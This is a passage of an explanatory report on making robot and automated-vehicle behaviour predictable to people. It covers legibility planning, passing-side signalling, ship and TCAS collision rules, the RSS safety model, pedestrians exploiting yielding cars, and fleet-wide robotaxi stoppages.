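Dragan and Srinivasa wrote a program that starts with the most efficient path and changes it step by step to raise the legibility score. With two goals, the score could keep rising however strange the path became. In the example with the cups, swinging 60 cm to the right would raise the probability at the halfway point from 76% to 87%, but the hand would travel 117 cm to reach a cup 41 cm away. The formula only compares the two cups, so it can't represent an observer who concludes that the robot is reaching for neither or has broken down.

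The program therefore needs a limit on how inefficient the path can be, which Dragan and Srinivasa call a trust region. To find a good limit, they recruited 320 people online and showed each a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. People stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the most efficient path, and the average score was highest at 40. Scores did not fall significantly above that limit, although the researchers had expected them to.

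With the most exaggerated path, at a limit of 320, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, a split that the average doesn't show. In a second study, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident, and more often right, with the path with a limit of 40 than with the efficient path or the most exaggerated one. They were also much more likely to think that the most exaggerated path led to neither goal.

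Another remedy is to model the observer's suspicion that the agent is acting randomly. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes planners that add an imaginary goal to represent random behaviour. The agent loses reward when the observer considers this goal likely, so it has a reason to avoid movements that look pointless.

### Committing to a side

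A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, but seldom needs to know its destination. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) note in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* that a robot and a pedestrian can fall into the "reciprocal dance", the same awkward shuffle that happens between two people in a corridor. The planner by Chiva Gil and colleagues in the previous section ends such standoffs by following a shared forecast. A robot can also end them by committing to a side early and visibly.

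Social Momentum, which Christoforos Mavrogiannis, Wil Thomason and Ross Knepper introduced in 2018, uses the angular momentum of a pair of agents to make a robot's movement show on which side it will pass. When two agents approach each other, their angular momentum is proportional to their closing speed multiplied by the distance by which they would miss on their current paths. Its sign gives the side on which they will pass, and it is zero if they are heading straight for each other. At a closing speed of 1.4 m/s, the product is 0.14 m²/s if they would miss by 10 cm, and it rises to 0.56 m²/s if the robot moves over so that they would miss by 40 cm. The robot earns reward for increasing the magnitude without changing the sign, so it turns a slight drift to one side into a clear one.

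Charlotte Cathcart and colleagues (2023) used nonlinear opinion dynamics for the same purpose. The robot's preference is a number z, positive for one side and negative for the other. A simple version of the idea is

rate of change of z = −z + u × tanh(z + b)

Here b is a cue, such as the person drifting to one side, and tanh is a curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The first term pulls the robot back to neutral, and the second reinforces its current preference with strength u. Without a cue, a small preference fades if u is 0.5. If u is 2, the robot can't stay undecided for long, because neutrality is unstable and even a tiny preference grows until z settles near 1.9 or −1.9.

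### Passing side or destination

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested whether showing the passing side helps people more than showing the destination. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in a laboratory. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the opposite way at 0.33 m/s. Everyone met the robot under five strategies, in varying order:

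- Destination: the robot made it clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- Fixed side: it signalled a passing side chosen at random beforehand.
- Adaptive side: it predicted which side the person preferred and signalled the other one.
- Social Momentum: it reinforced whichever passing side was emerging.
- No signal: it only avoided collisions and drove efficiently.

The researchers calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity. An encounter counted as resolved once this distance stayed above 0.8 metres until they had passed. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did, and participants rated it on nine-point scales:

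| Strategy | Resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three passing-side strategies resolved encounters about a second or more earlier than the other two. People also accelerated significantly less with these strategies, which suggests they had to adjust their walking less abruptly. Only Social Momentum and the adaptive strategy were rated more competent than the robot without a signal. People felt significantly less discomfort with the adaptive strategy than with the fixed-side and destination strategies, but no strategy differed significantly on this measure from the robot without a signal.

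Showing the destination helped little because participants had already watched the robot drive from one end of the hallway to the other and knew where it was heading. The efficient path was also the most legible, so the robot drove down the middle, and some participants complained that it ignored where they were.

Pedestrians and robots passed on the same side in 69% of all encounters, so people had a preferred side, but this preference does not explain the results. The destination strategy followed it most often, in 81% of encounters, and performed worst. The fixed-side robot followed it only about half the time, yet still resolved encounters early.

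It is less certain whether participants understood the robot better. They rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where it wanted to go, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the five strategies. That wording may have made people think of the robot's destination rather than the side on which it would pass them. The strategies also did not differ significantly in how much people turned unnecessarily, or in ratings of effort, time pressure and performance.

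After the study, Goyal and colleagues added the measure of when an encounter was resolved. This measure also rises when the robot gets out of the way early, even if the person has not noticed. Social Momentum made the widest and earliest swerves and did the largest share of the avoidance, so part of its advantage may come from giving way rather than from legibility. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge these effects are difficult to separate. A clearer test would be to interrupt the approach and ask people which side the robot was about to take.

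### Distracted pedestrians

Many pedestrians are distracted by a phone or a conversation. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the cost in the observer's model by a number λ, so a higher λ makes the observer less sure of any goal. In the example with the cups, doubling λ lowers the probability that the observer assigns to the right-hand cup at the halfway point from 61% to 55% on the straight path and from 76% to 64% on the detour. A distracted observer of the detour would still be slightly surer (64%) than an attentive observer of the straight path (61%).

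In the second study, 45 new participants did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met the robot under three conditions: Social Momentum, the adaptive strategy and no signal. The distraction worked, as average mental demand was 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the first study, and walking speed fell from 1.11 to 0.96 m/s.

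Encounters with distracted people were resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before with the adaptive strategy and 0.81 seconds before with no signal. Social Momentum thus resolved encounters 1.54 seconds earlier than no signal, compared with 1.35 seconds earlier among attentive people. Distracted people also accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with no signal, by 0.19 m/s² at a typical walking speed. The adaptive strategy's reduction in acceleration was not significant.

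The researchers found no evidence for their expectation that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. Distracted people also gave the three strategies similar ratings. The comparison between attentive and distracted people is weaker than the comparison between strategies, because the researchers took the attentive data from the first study and did not randomly assign participants to the two groups.

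Both studies used mostly young people from one university, who met a single robot moving at about a third of their walking speed. A faster robot would give people less time to notice a swerve and would make a misunderstanding more dangerous.

### Adjusting how expressive a movement is

A robot does not need to exaggerate its movements when nobody is watching or when speed matters most. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) present a method that lets a developer choose how clearly a robot's movement shows its intent, on a scale from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible).

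They generated many paths to each goal and scored every point by how strongly its position suggested the true goal, giving early points more weight. They then ranked the paths by total score to give each a label between −1 and 1. Next, they trained a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, to produce a path for any requested label. A second diffusion model converts the path into the robot's movements.

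In simulated tasks with two blocks, the robot reached the right block every time. At the most legible setting, it kept as far from the wrong block as it did with an earlier method that could only produce highly legible motion. In the three-dimensional task, its separation score for one of the blocks was 3.88, compared with 3.85 for the earlier method and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model. Legibility also rose smoothly with the requested label.

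The labels come from ranking the curves by legibility, so a label of 0 only means that about half the curves were more legible. Shi and colleagues describe 0 as the most predictable movement, but such a curve need not be the most efficient one or the one people expect. No people took part in the tests, so it is unknown whether observers would notice the difference between labels of, say, 0.5 and 1.

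### Several observers

The right amount of exaggeration also depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier methods assumed the observer could always see the robot's exact position. A person facing the robot across a table can easily see its hand swing to the right, but a person sitting to the robot's right sees the hand coming towards them, which is harder to judge. Their method therefore scores the path as it appears from the observer's viewpoint.

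Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, confirmed that viewing angle affects how well people can read a movement. They compared ten ways of scoring legibility by showing people parts of the same set of movements and asking them to guess the goal. A robot may also be out of sight for part of its route. The planners that Lepers and colleagues describe can account for this, for example by choosing a route where the observer can see the robot.

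When several people are watching, a movement that is clear to one may mislead another. Suppose two people walk towards a robot side by side, with a gap between them wide enough for it to pass through. The robot needs to show each person that it will pass on their inner side. If it swings away from one, it heads towards the other, who may think it is about to block their way. As with the middle cup of three, its clearest path is straight through the gap. If the gap is narrow, neither person may be sure of the robot's intention until it is close, and it would do better to slow down or signal in some other way, such as with a light.

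## What can shared rules and signals add?

Two agents can make their intentions clear and still get stuck. Suppose two careful drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each slows down early to show that the other may go first. Each understands the other correctly, but neither crosses. An agent can make its own choice clear, but whether that choice works depends on what the other agent does.

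A common rule can assign each driver a role before they meet. The role depends on something both drivers can observe, such as which car is going uphill, much as it depends on a traffic light in a correlated equilibrium. Ship crews and pilots have relied on such rules for decades.

### Ships: one turns, the other holds its course

Ships turn and stop slowly, so their crews need to agree early. The international collision regulations of 1972, which NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* reprints, assign roles by position. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. When their paths cross, Rule 15, as published by Portreath Harbour, requires the vessel with the other on its starboard side to keep clear.

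Under Rule 16, the vessel that gives way must act early and substantially. Under Rule 17, the other vessel must keep its course and speed. If it slowed down out of courtesy, it could spoil the first vessel's plan to pass behind it. Rule 8 requires changes of course or speed to be large enough, where circumstances allow, for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, and it discourages a series of small changes. A turn of 5 degrees moves a ship only about 160 metres sideways over a nautical mile, which another crew could mistake for loose steering. A turn of 30 degrees moves it about 930 metres.

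Roles help only if both crews agree on which rule applies. A crew that is unsure whether it is meeting another vessel head-on, overtaking it or at risk of hitting it must assume that it is. An overtaking vessel must also keep clear even if the angle between the two vessels later changes, so the roles don't switch.

The regulations also cover a vessel that fails to give way. The other vessel may manoeuvre once the failure becomes apparent, and must do so when the first vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. It should avoid turning to port if the first vessel is on its port side, because the first vessel will probably turn to starboard to pass behind it, and the two turns could make them collide.

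These roles work for pairs of vessels. A ship with one vessel on each side may have to hold its course for one and turn for the other. Rule 2 allows crews to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but then they have to guess again what other crews will do.

### Aircraft: one climbs, the other descends

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how it works above 20,000 feet. TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should not manoeuvre yet, because nothing coordinates their choices. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and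 the other to descend.

Each crew should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at that rate for 25 seconds, they move 1,250 feet apart, whereas they gain no separation if both descend equally fast.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that their heights differed by no more than about 50 feet. The Boeing was slightly lower, so TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both jets, selected it to descend. The difference was too small to matter for safety, but it broke the tie because both computers used it in the same way.

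A controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through. The last minute went as follows:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
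| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

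The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. According to the FAA, the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The danger came from having two sources of instructions with no agreed order of priority.

Both crews followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, while the Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller. The BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also noted that the Tupolev's crew had not considered that the Boeing was very likely receiving the opposite advisory. In the terms of the first section, the surprise came from a wrong model of the other crew, not from random behaviour.

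TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only under strict conditions. For instance, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set strict conditions because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust the system less. The conditions were not met at Überlingen.

A near miss in January 2001 had already warned of this danger. A Japan Air Lines 747 followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS advised it to climb. A DC-10 was descending towards the same point on its own TCAS advice. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

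In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strengthened its procedures from November 2003, stressing that pilots should follow TCAS advice and not manoeuvre against it. A new version of TCAS, published in 2008, could reverse its advice in more cases when one aircraft follows another up or down. It also replaced "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

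People do not always obey a clear rule. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) relays a news summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision in 2011. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions.

### A safe distance between cars

Cars are too close together, and too numerous, for a controller or computer to assign a role in every encounter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical limits on driving. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. The limits include a minimum distance from the car ahead:

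d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

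Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². The distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or 25.7 metres. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 38.1 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |

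*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following the RSS model do not collide along their direction of travel. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the full set of rules would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. These guarantees hold only while every car stays within the assumed limits. If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, a car following 25.7 metres behind and braking at 4 m/s² hits it at about 38 km/h. If the following car braked at 8 m/s², it would stop just in time.

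RSS limits what other road users may do, but it does not make their behaviour within those limits easy to forecast. A car that brakes hard for no reason complies with the distance rule as long as it brakes no harder than B, because the car behind is responsible for the gap. The rule would therefore permit much of the phantom braking described earlier. It would prevent the resulting crashes only if the drivers behind kept the RSS distance, and human drivers often follow more closely.

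### Standards and laws

Two manufacturers can both use RSS and still disagree about what other cars might do. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the minimum assumptions to make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. For a car following another, these include how hard the car in front may brake. The standard does not set the values, so one manufacturer could assume 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s², which would lead to the different distances in the table above.

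UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h to stay normally at least 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres, behind the one in front. The vehicle must also avoid hitting a car that cuts in, provided the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and enough time remains before a collision. If the automated vehicle is 10 m/s faster than the car, the remaining time must be more than 1.18 seconds for this requirement to apply. The regulation thus separates manoeuvres a vehicle must be ready for from those it can't be expected to handle.

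The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, call for anticipatory driving with steady, gentle changes of speed, which gives people behind more time to react. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard suggests behaviour already familiar to other drivers, but it leaves much to interpretation. US federal vehicle standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection rather than driving decisions, but the regulator can step in after a problem appears, as it did when Cruise and Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly.

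These rules mostly require the vehicle to anticipate others, and none of them includes a test of how well other people can predict what the vehicle will do. A regulator could add one by showing people recordings of the vehicle approaching junctions, stopping each recording early and asking what the vehicle will do next.

### Lights and messages

A vehicle could also announce its intention. In a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues (2019), 28 people felt safer about crossing in front of a yielding automated vehicle when a display on its front showed that it was giving way.

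People can rely on such displays too much. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 60 people each made 50 crossings in a simulator. A light normally came on only when the approaching vehicle was yielding, but in two trials it came on and the vehicle kept going. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked into the road. Volunteers in a simulator are in no danger from traffic, so the share on a real street could be lower. Still, the result suggests many people had stopped checking whether the vehicle was slowing down.

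Pedestrians may also act on a display meant for someone else. If a vehicle displays "walk", someone on the far pavement may step in front of a different car. A display that reads "stopping" describes only the vehicle carrying it, and pedestrians can check the message against that vehicle's movement.

A vehicle can send a message to a particular recipient and ask for a reply. Many existing systems broadcast a vehicle's position, speed and direction, which leaves the receiver to predict what the vehicle will do next. *A Generic Approach towards Maneuver Coordination for Automated Vehicles* (Lehmann, Günther and Wolf, 2018) proposes that each vehicle send its planned path and, if it needs cooperation, the path it would prefer. Another vehicle accepts by changing its own plan to make room. A driver merging onto a motorway could then know, before moving towards a gap, that it will open.

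The receiver still has to decide whether to believe the message. A digital signature can show who sent it, but not that it is true. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied a traffic-light system that relies on messages from cars. In simulation, false data from a single car could make traffic flow 23.4% worse than it would be without the system.

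False messages about intentions are harder to detect than false messages about position. A car can check another car's reported position against its own camera images, but it can't check a message that the other car will yield until that car slows down or doesn't. In the crossing game, a driver who receives "after you" should go only if at least five in six such messages are true, the same threshold as for a green light. Manufacturers would also have to agree in advance whether a car should follow a message or its sensors when the two conflict. Otherwise, two cars could follow different sources, as two aircraft did at Überlingen when one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system.

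### One prediction model for every manufacturer

Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that manufacturers develop a shared prediction model as an industry standard, for use with the planning method described earlier. The shared model would mainly settle ties, such as which of two cars goes first at a merge. The planning method ended such standoffs in simulation, but those tests did not involve competing manufacturers.

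Two cars can make conflicting decisions even when they use the same model. Suppose they reach a merge together, and small sensor errors lead each to place itself half a metre ahead. If the model favours the car in front, both expect to go first. The same mismatch could arise if only one car has installed a new version of the model. On aircraft, TCAS avoids this problem because the two computers coordinate before advising the crews. Cars could likewise confirm their roles with a short message.

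Pedestrians and human drivers won't run the model, so it must also match what they expect, including local customs such as the Pittsburgh Left. If one large company supplied most of the training data, its cars' habits could become the standard for everyone. It would be better for a public regulator or an independent standards body to approve the model.

Aviation offers a precedent. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, identified two safety problems in the old version, and one American and one European standards body then approved the new version's specification in 2008. But TCAS logic is much easier to inspect than a neural network trained on traffic, and manufacturers would probably want to update a driving model more often. A fault in that model could also affect every fleet at once, a danger discussed in the next section.

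Manufacturers may also gain by departing from the standard. Chiva Gil and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2022) on competing brands of automated cars, and warn that without a common convention manufacturers may adopt exploitative strategies that compromise safety. A common model would not by itself remove that incentive.

In the crossing game, suppose that the shared model gives each car priority in half of its meetings, so that a car that follows it averages 0.5. One manufacturer then programs its cars always to go. If other cars recognise the brand and yield, a pushy car scores 1 when it meets one of them, but −10 when it meets another pushy car. Let s be the share of pushy cars on the road. The average scores are

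pushy car: 1 − 11s

car that follows the model: 0.5(1 − s)

Pushing benefits the manufacturer while its market share s is below 1/21, or just under 5%. The manufacturer could remove this limit by having its cars follow the shared model when they meet each other. It would then gain at any market share, until a second manufacturer did the same and the two manufacturers' cars met each other.

A pushy car's advantage depends on other cars recognising its brand. If they couldn't recognise it, they would go whenever they had priority, and the pushy car would average −4.5 against them. But hiding the brand would be a poor defence, because it works by letting crashes happen. A regulator could instead run each manufacturer's software through the same simulated encounters and check how often it goes when the shared model gives another car priority.

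Manufacturers could start by agreeing on a short list of tie-breaking rules for merges, narrow roads and junctions without signs. This list would be simpler than a full prediction model. Regulators could read and test the rules, and human drivers could learn them, as ships' crews learn Rule 15. Manufacturers would then need the shared model only for encounters the list does not cover.

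## When does predictability do harm?

If a car follows a rule that lets careful drivers predict what it will do, pushy drivers can use the same rule to take advantage of it. Other problems arise when many agents run the same software or act on the same information. One fault can then stop a whole fleet, and one piece of traffic advice can send every driver down the same road. These shared failures and crowding come from agents being alike rather than from their being predictable, and agents can be predictable without being alike.

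### Opponents who profit from a forecast

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin without seeing the other's. The matcher wins a point from the other player if both coins show the same side, and loses a point if they don't. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability q. The other player's average scores are

tails: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

heads: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If q is 0.6, the other player shows tails every time and gains 0.2 points a round. Knowing q brings no gain only when q is 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the other player's choices, so in the only equilibrium both players toss their coins. Here a player who forecasts correctly gains at the other's expense, whereas in the crossing game both cars gain when each can forecast the other.

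Predictability can harm security guards because attackers can exploit it. Suppose one patrol covers two airport terminals. An attacker gains 4 by reaching terminal A unguarded, 1 by reaching terminal B unguarded, and nothing at a guarded terminal. If the patrol keeps to a timetable, the attacker waits until it leaves A and gains 4. If the patrol tosses a coin each day, attacking A brings an average of 2. If it chooses at random each day with an 80% chance of A, attacking either terminal brings an average of 0.8, and any other split would let the attacker average more at one of them. An attacker who watches for months may learn the 80% figure but still won't know where the patrol will be tomorrow.

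Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in 2007 to make their security hard for attackers to predict. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California developed it to choose the times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR calculates how often to guard each place, then draws a schedule at random. The officers have the schedule, so they can predict each other's movements while an attacker can't. Attacks on airports are too rare for anyone to measure directly how many the random schedules prevent.

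### A car that always gives way

In the crossing game, a car that others know will always yield never crashes, but it has to wait while everyone else goes first. The wait grows steeply as the crossing gets busier. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random moments and each steps out immediately, and the car needs five clear seconds to get past. The car's average wait is 1.5 seconds if a pedestrian arrives every ten seconds on average, 17 seconds if one arrives every two seconds, and over two minutes if one arrives every second.

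Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars. In his model of "crosswalk chicken", as UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes it, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car, knowing that it will not be drunk or distracted and will obey the law. He expected this to slow automated vehicles in cities and so discourage people from adopting them. He also thought it might encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, so pedestrians could benefit even though passengers would travel more slowly.

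The crossing game gives the same result with a crash penalty of 1,000, at which a pedestrian should go only if fewer than about one car in 500 fails to yield. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 100 fails to yield, but go if only one automated car in 10,000 does. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball's argument requires pedestrians to know which kind of car is coming. With these figures, pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart should keep waiting until about 81% of cars are automated.

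### Do people take advantage?

In games, people do exploit an agent that predictably yields. In an experiment in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), some participants met a self-driving car that yielded even when it had the right of way. Once they realised this, they tended to exploit it at every opportunity, although they understood that it was unfair. Other participants met a car that switched to a punishing mode in the round after they first bullied it. Most of them stopped within a few rounds.

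Results from driving simulators are mixed. Unni, Weber and colleagues found that drivers under time pressure were more willing to merge in front of highly automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles* (2017) reported that most drivers in a trial by the Transport Research Laboratory in Britain did not change their behaviour. Yet *Driverless cars make human motorists take more chances*, apparently about the same trial, reported that drivers were more likely to pull out in front of a car if they knew a computer was driving it. Both reports could be right if a minority of drivers changed their behaviour a lot.

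*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's recordings of real traffic to compare 706 cases where a human driver cut in front of a Waymo vehicle with 3,172 where one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo vehicles and 9.57 metres for human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit a car that will not contest the gap or feel safer in front of one that brakes reliably.

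Differences in speed may be a less worrying explanation. Drivers who cut in were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo vehicle, but only 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven one. If each vehicle held its speed, both typical gaps would be about 13 metres after three seconds. Gaps under 5 metres were also less common in front of the Waymo vehicle (9.1% of cases, against 14.4%). The recordings show that people drive differently around these vehicles, but are weak evidence of bullying.

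### Yielding on conditions

One proposed remedy is to leave pedestrians slightly unsure whether the vehicle will stop. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. Whenever the two were on course to meet, the vehicle slowed down with a probability set by a game-theoretic model. The vehicle went first in 43% of these conflicts, whereas one that always yielded would never have gone first.

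However, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a passenger could stop it at any moment. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a delay of about three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an intrusion into their personal space rather than an injury. The threat of such an intrusion might be enough for a slow delivery robot, but at 50 km/h, even a small chance that the car won't stop threatens someone's life.

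A car can avoid giving way every time without choosing at random. It could follow a rule that everyone can learn, taking its turn whenever it has priority and the other person has room to stop, and braking only if they come anyway. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that drivers in a virtual-reality simulator had better experiences with a car that responded to their behaviour in familiar ways than with one that always or never yielded. But people who know that the car will brake in an emergency can still push in. The punishing car in the 2019 experiment discouraged this because it met the same people again. A car in a city seldom does, so traffic police or cameras would have to deter them instead.

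### When a whole fleet stops

Suppose a city has 1,000 automated vehicles. In one version of the city, each has a 1% chance of stopping on any given day, independently of the others. In the other, all 1,000 share a fault that has a 1% chance of stopping them together:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 10 | 10 |
| Usual number | 4 to 16 | 0 |
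| Chance that more than 25 stop | Less than 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Worst realistic day | About 25 | 1,000 |

The consequences differ even though the averages are equal. If crews can remove 20 vehicles an hour, they need half an hour to clear ten and just over two days to clear 1,000. Meanwhile, the stopped vehicles block buses, ambulances and the crews themselves.

Waymo's vehicles had a shared failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.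 Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the outage.

Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is probably a misreading, because one vehicle can stop several times and, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Waymo had just over 800 vehicles in the whole Bay Area. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

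A cautious habit that works on ordinary days can fail suddenly when requests for help arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose 20 workers each need a minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, they keep up. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a vehicle that asks for help waits half an hour. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per vehicle. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also pointed out that some robotaxis in the jam were blocking others, which is hard to untangle if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

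### Later cases

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of a fast ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A Chinese technology column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule to stop on the spot. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. Baidu had not commented on the cause when China suspended new permits for automated vehicles in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

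Stopping is a sensible response for one car that loses its connection on a quiet street, but it creates a hazard when 100 cars do it together on a ring road.

Vehicles with the same software can also make the same mistake in the same place. Three driverless Waymo vehicles drove into a freeway construction zone in California on 5 November 2026, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The state then banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city. Later that month, several Waymo taxis stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco. Waymo paused its service there before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This kept the streets clear for emergency crews but left passengers without the taxis.

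Shared software also has a large advantage, because one correction reaches every vehicle. After the blackout, Waymo gave its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out without requesting help. The company can now send such instructions to its entire fleet, according to a Waymo director quoted by Wang, so a wrong instruction would also reach every vehicle.

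### Everyone on the same road

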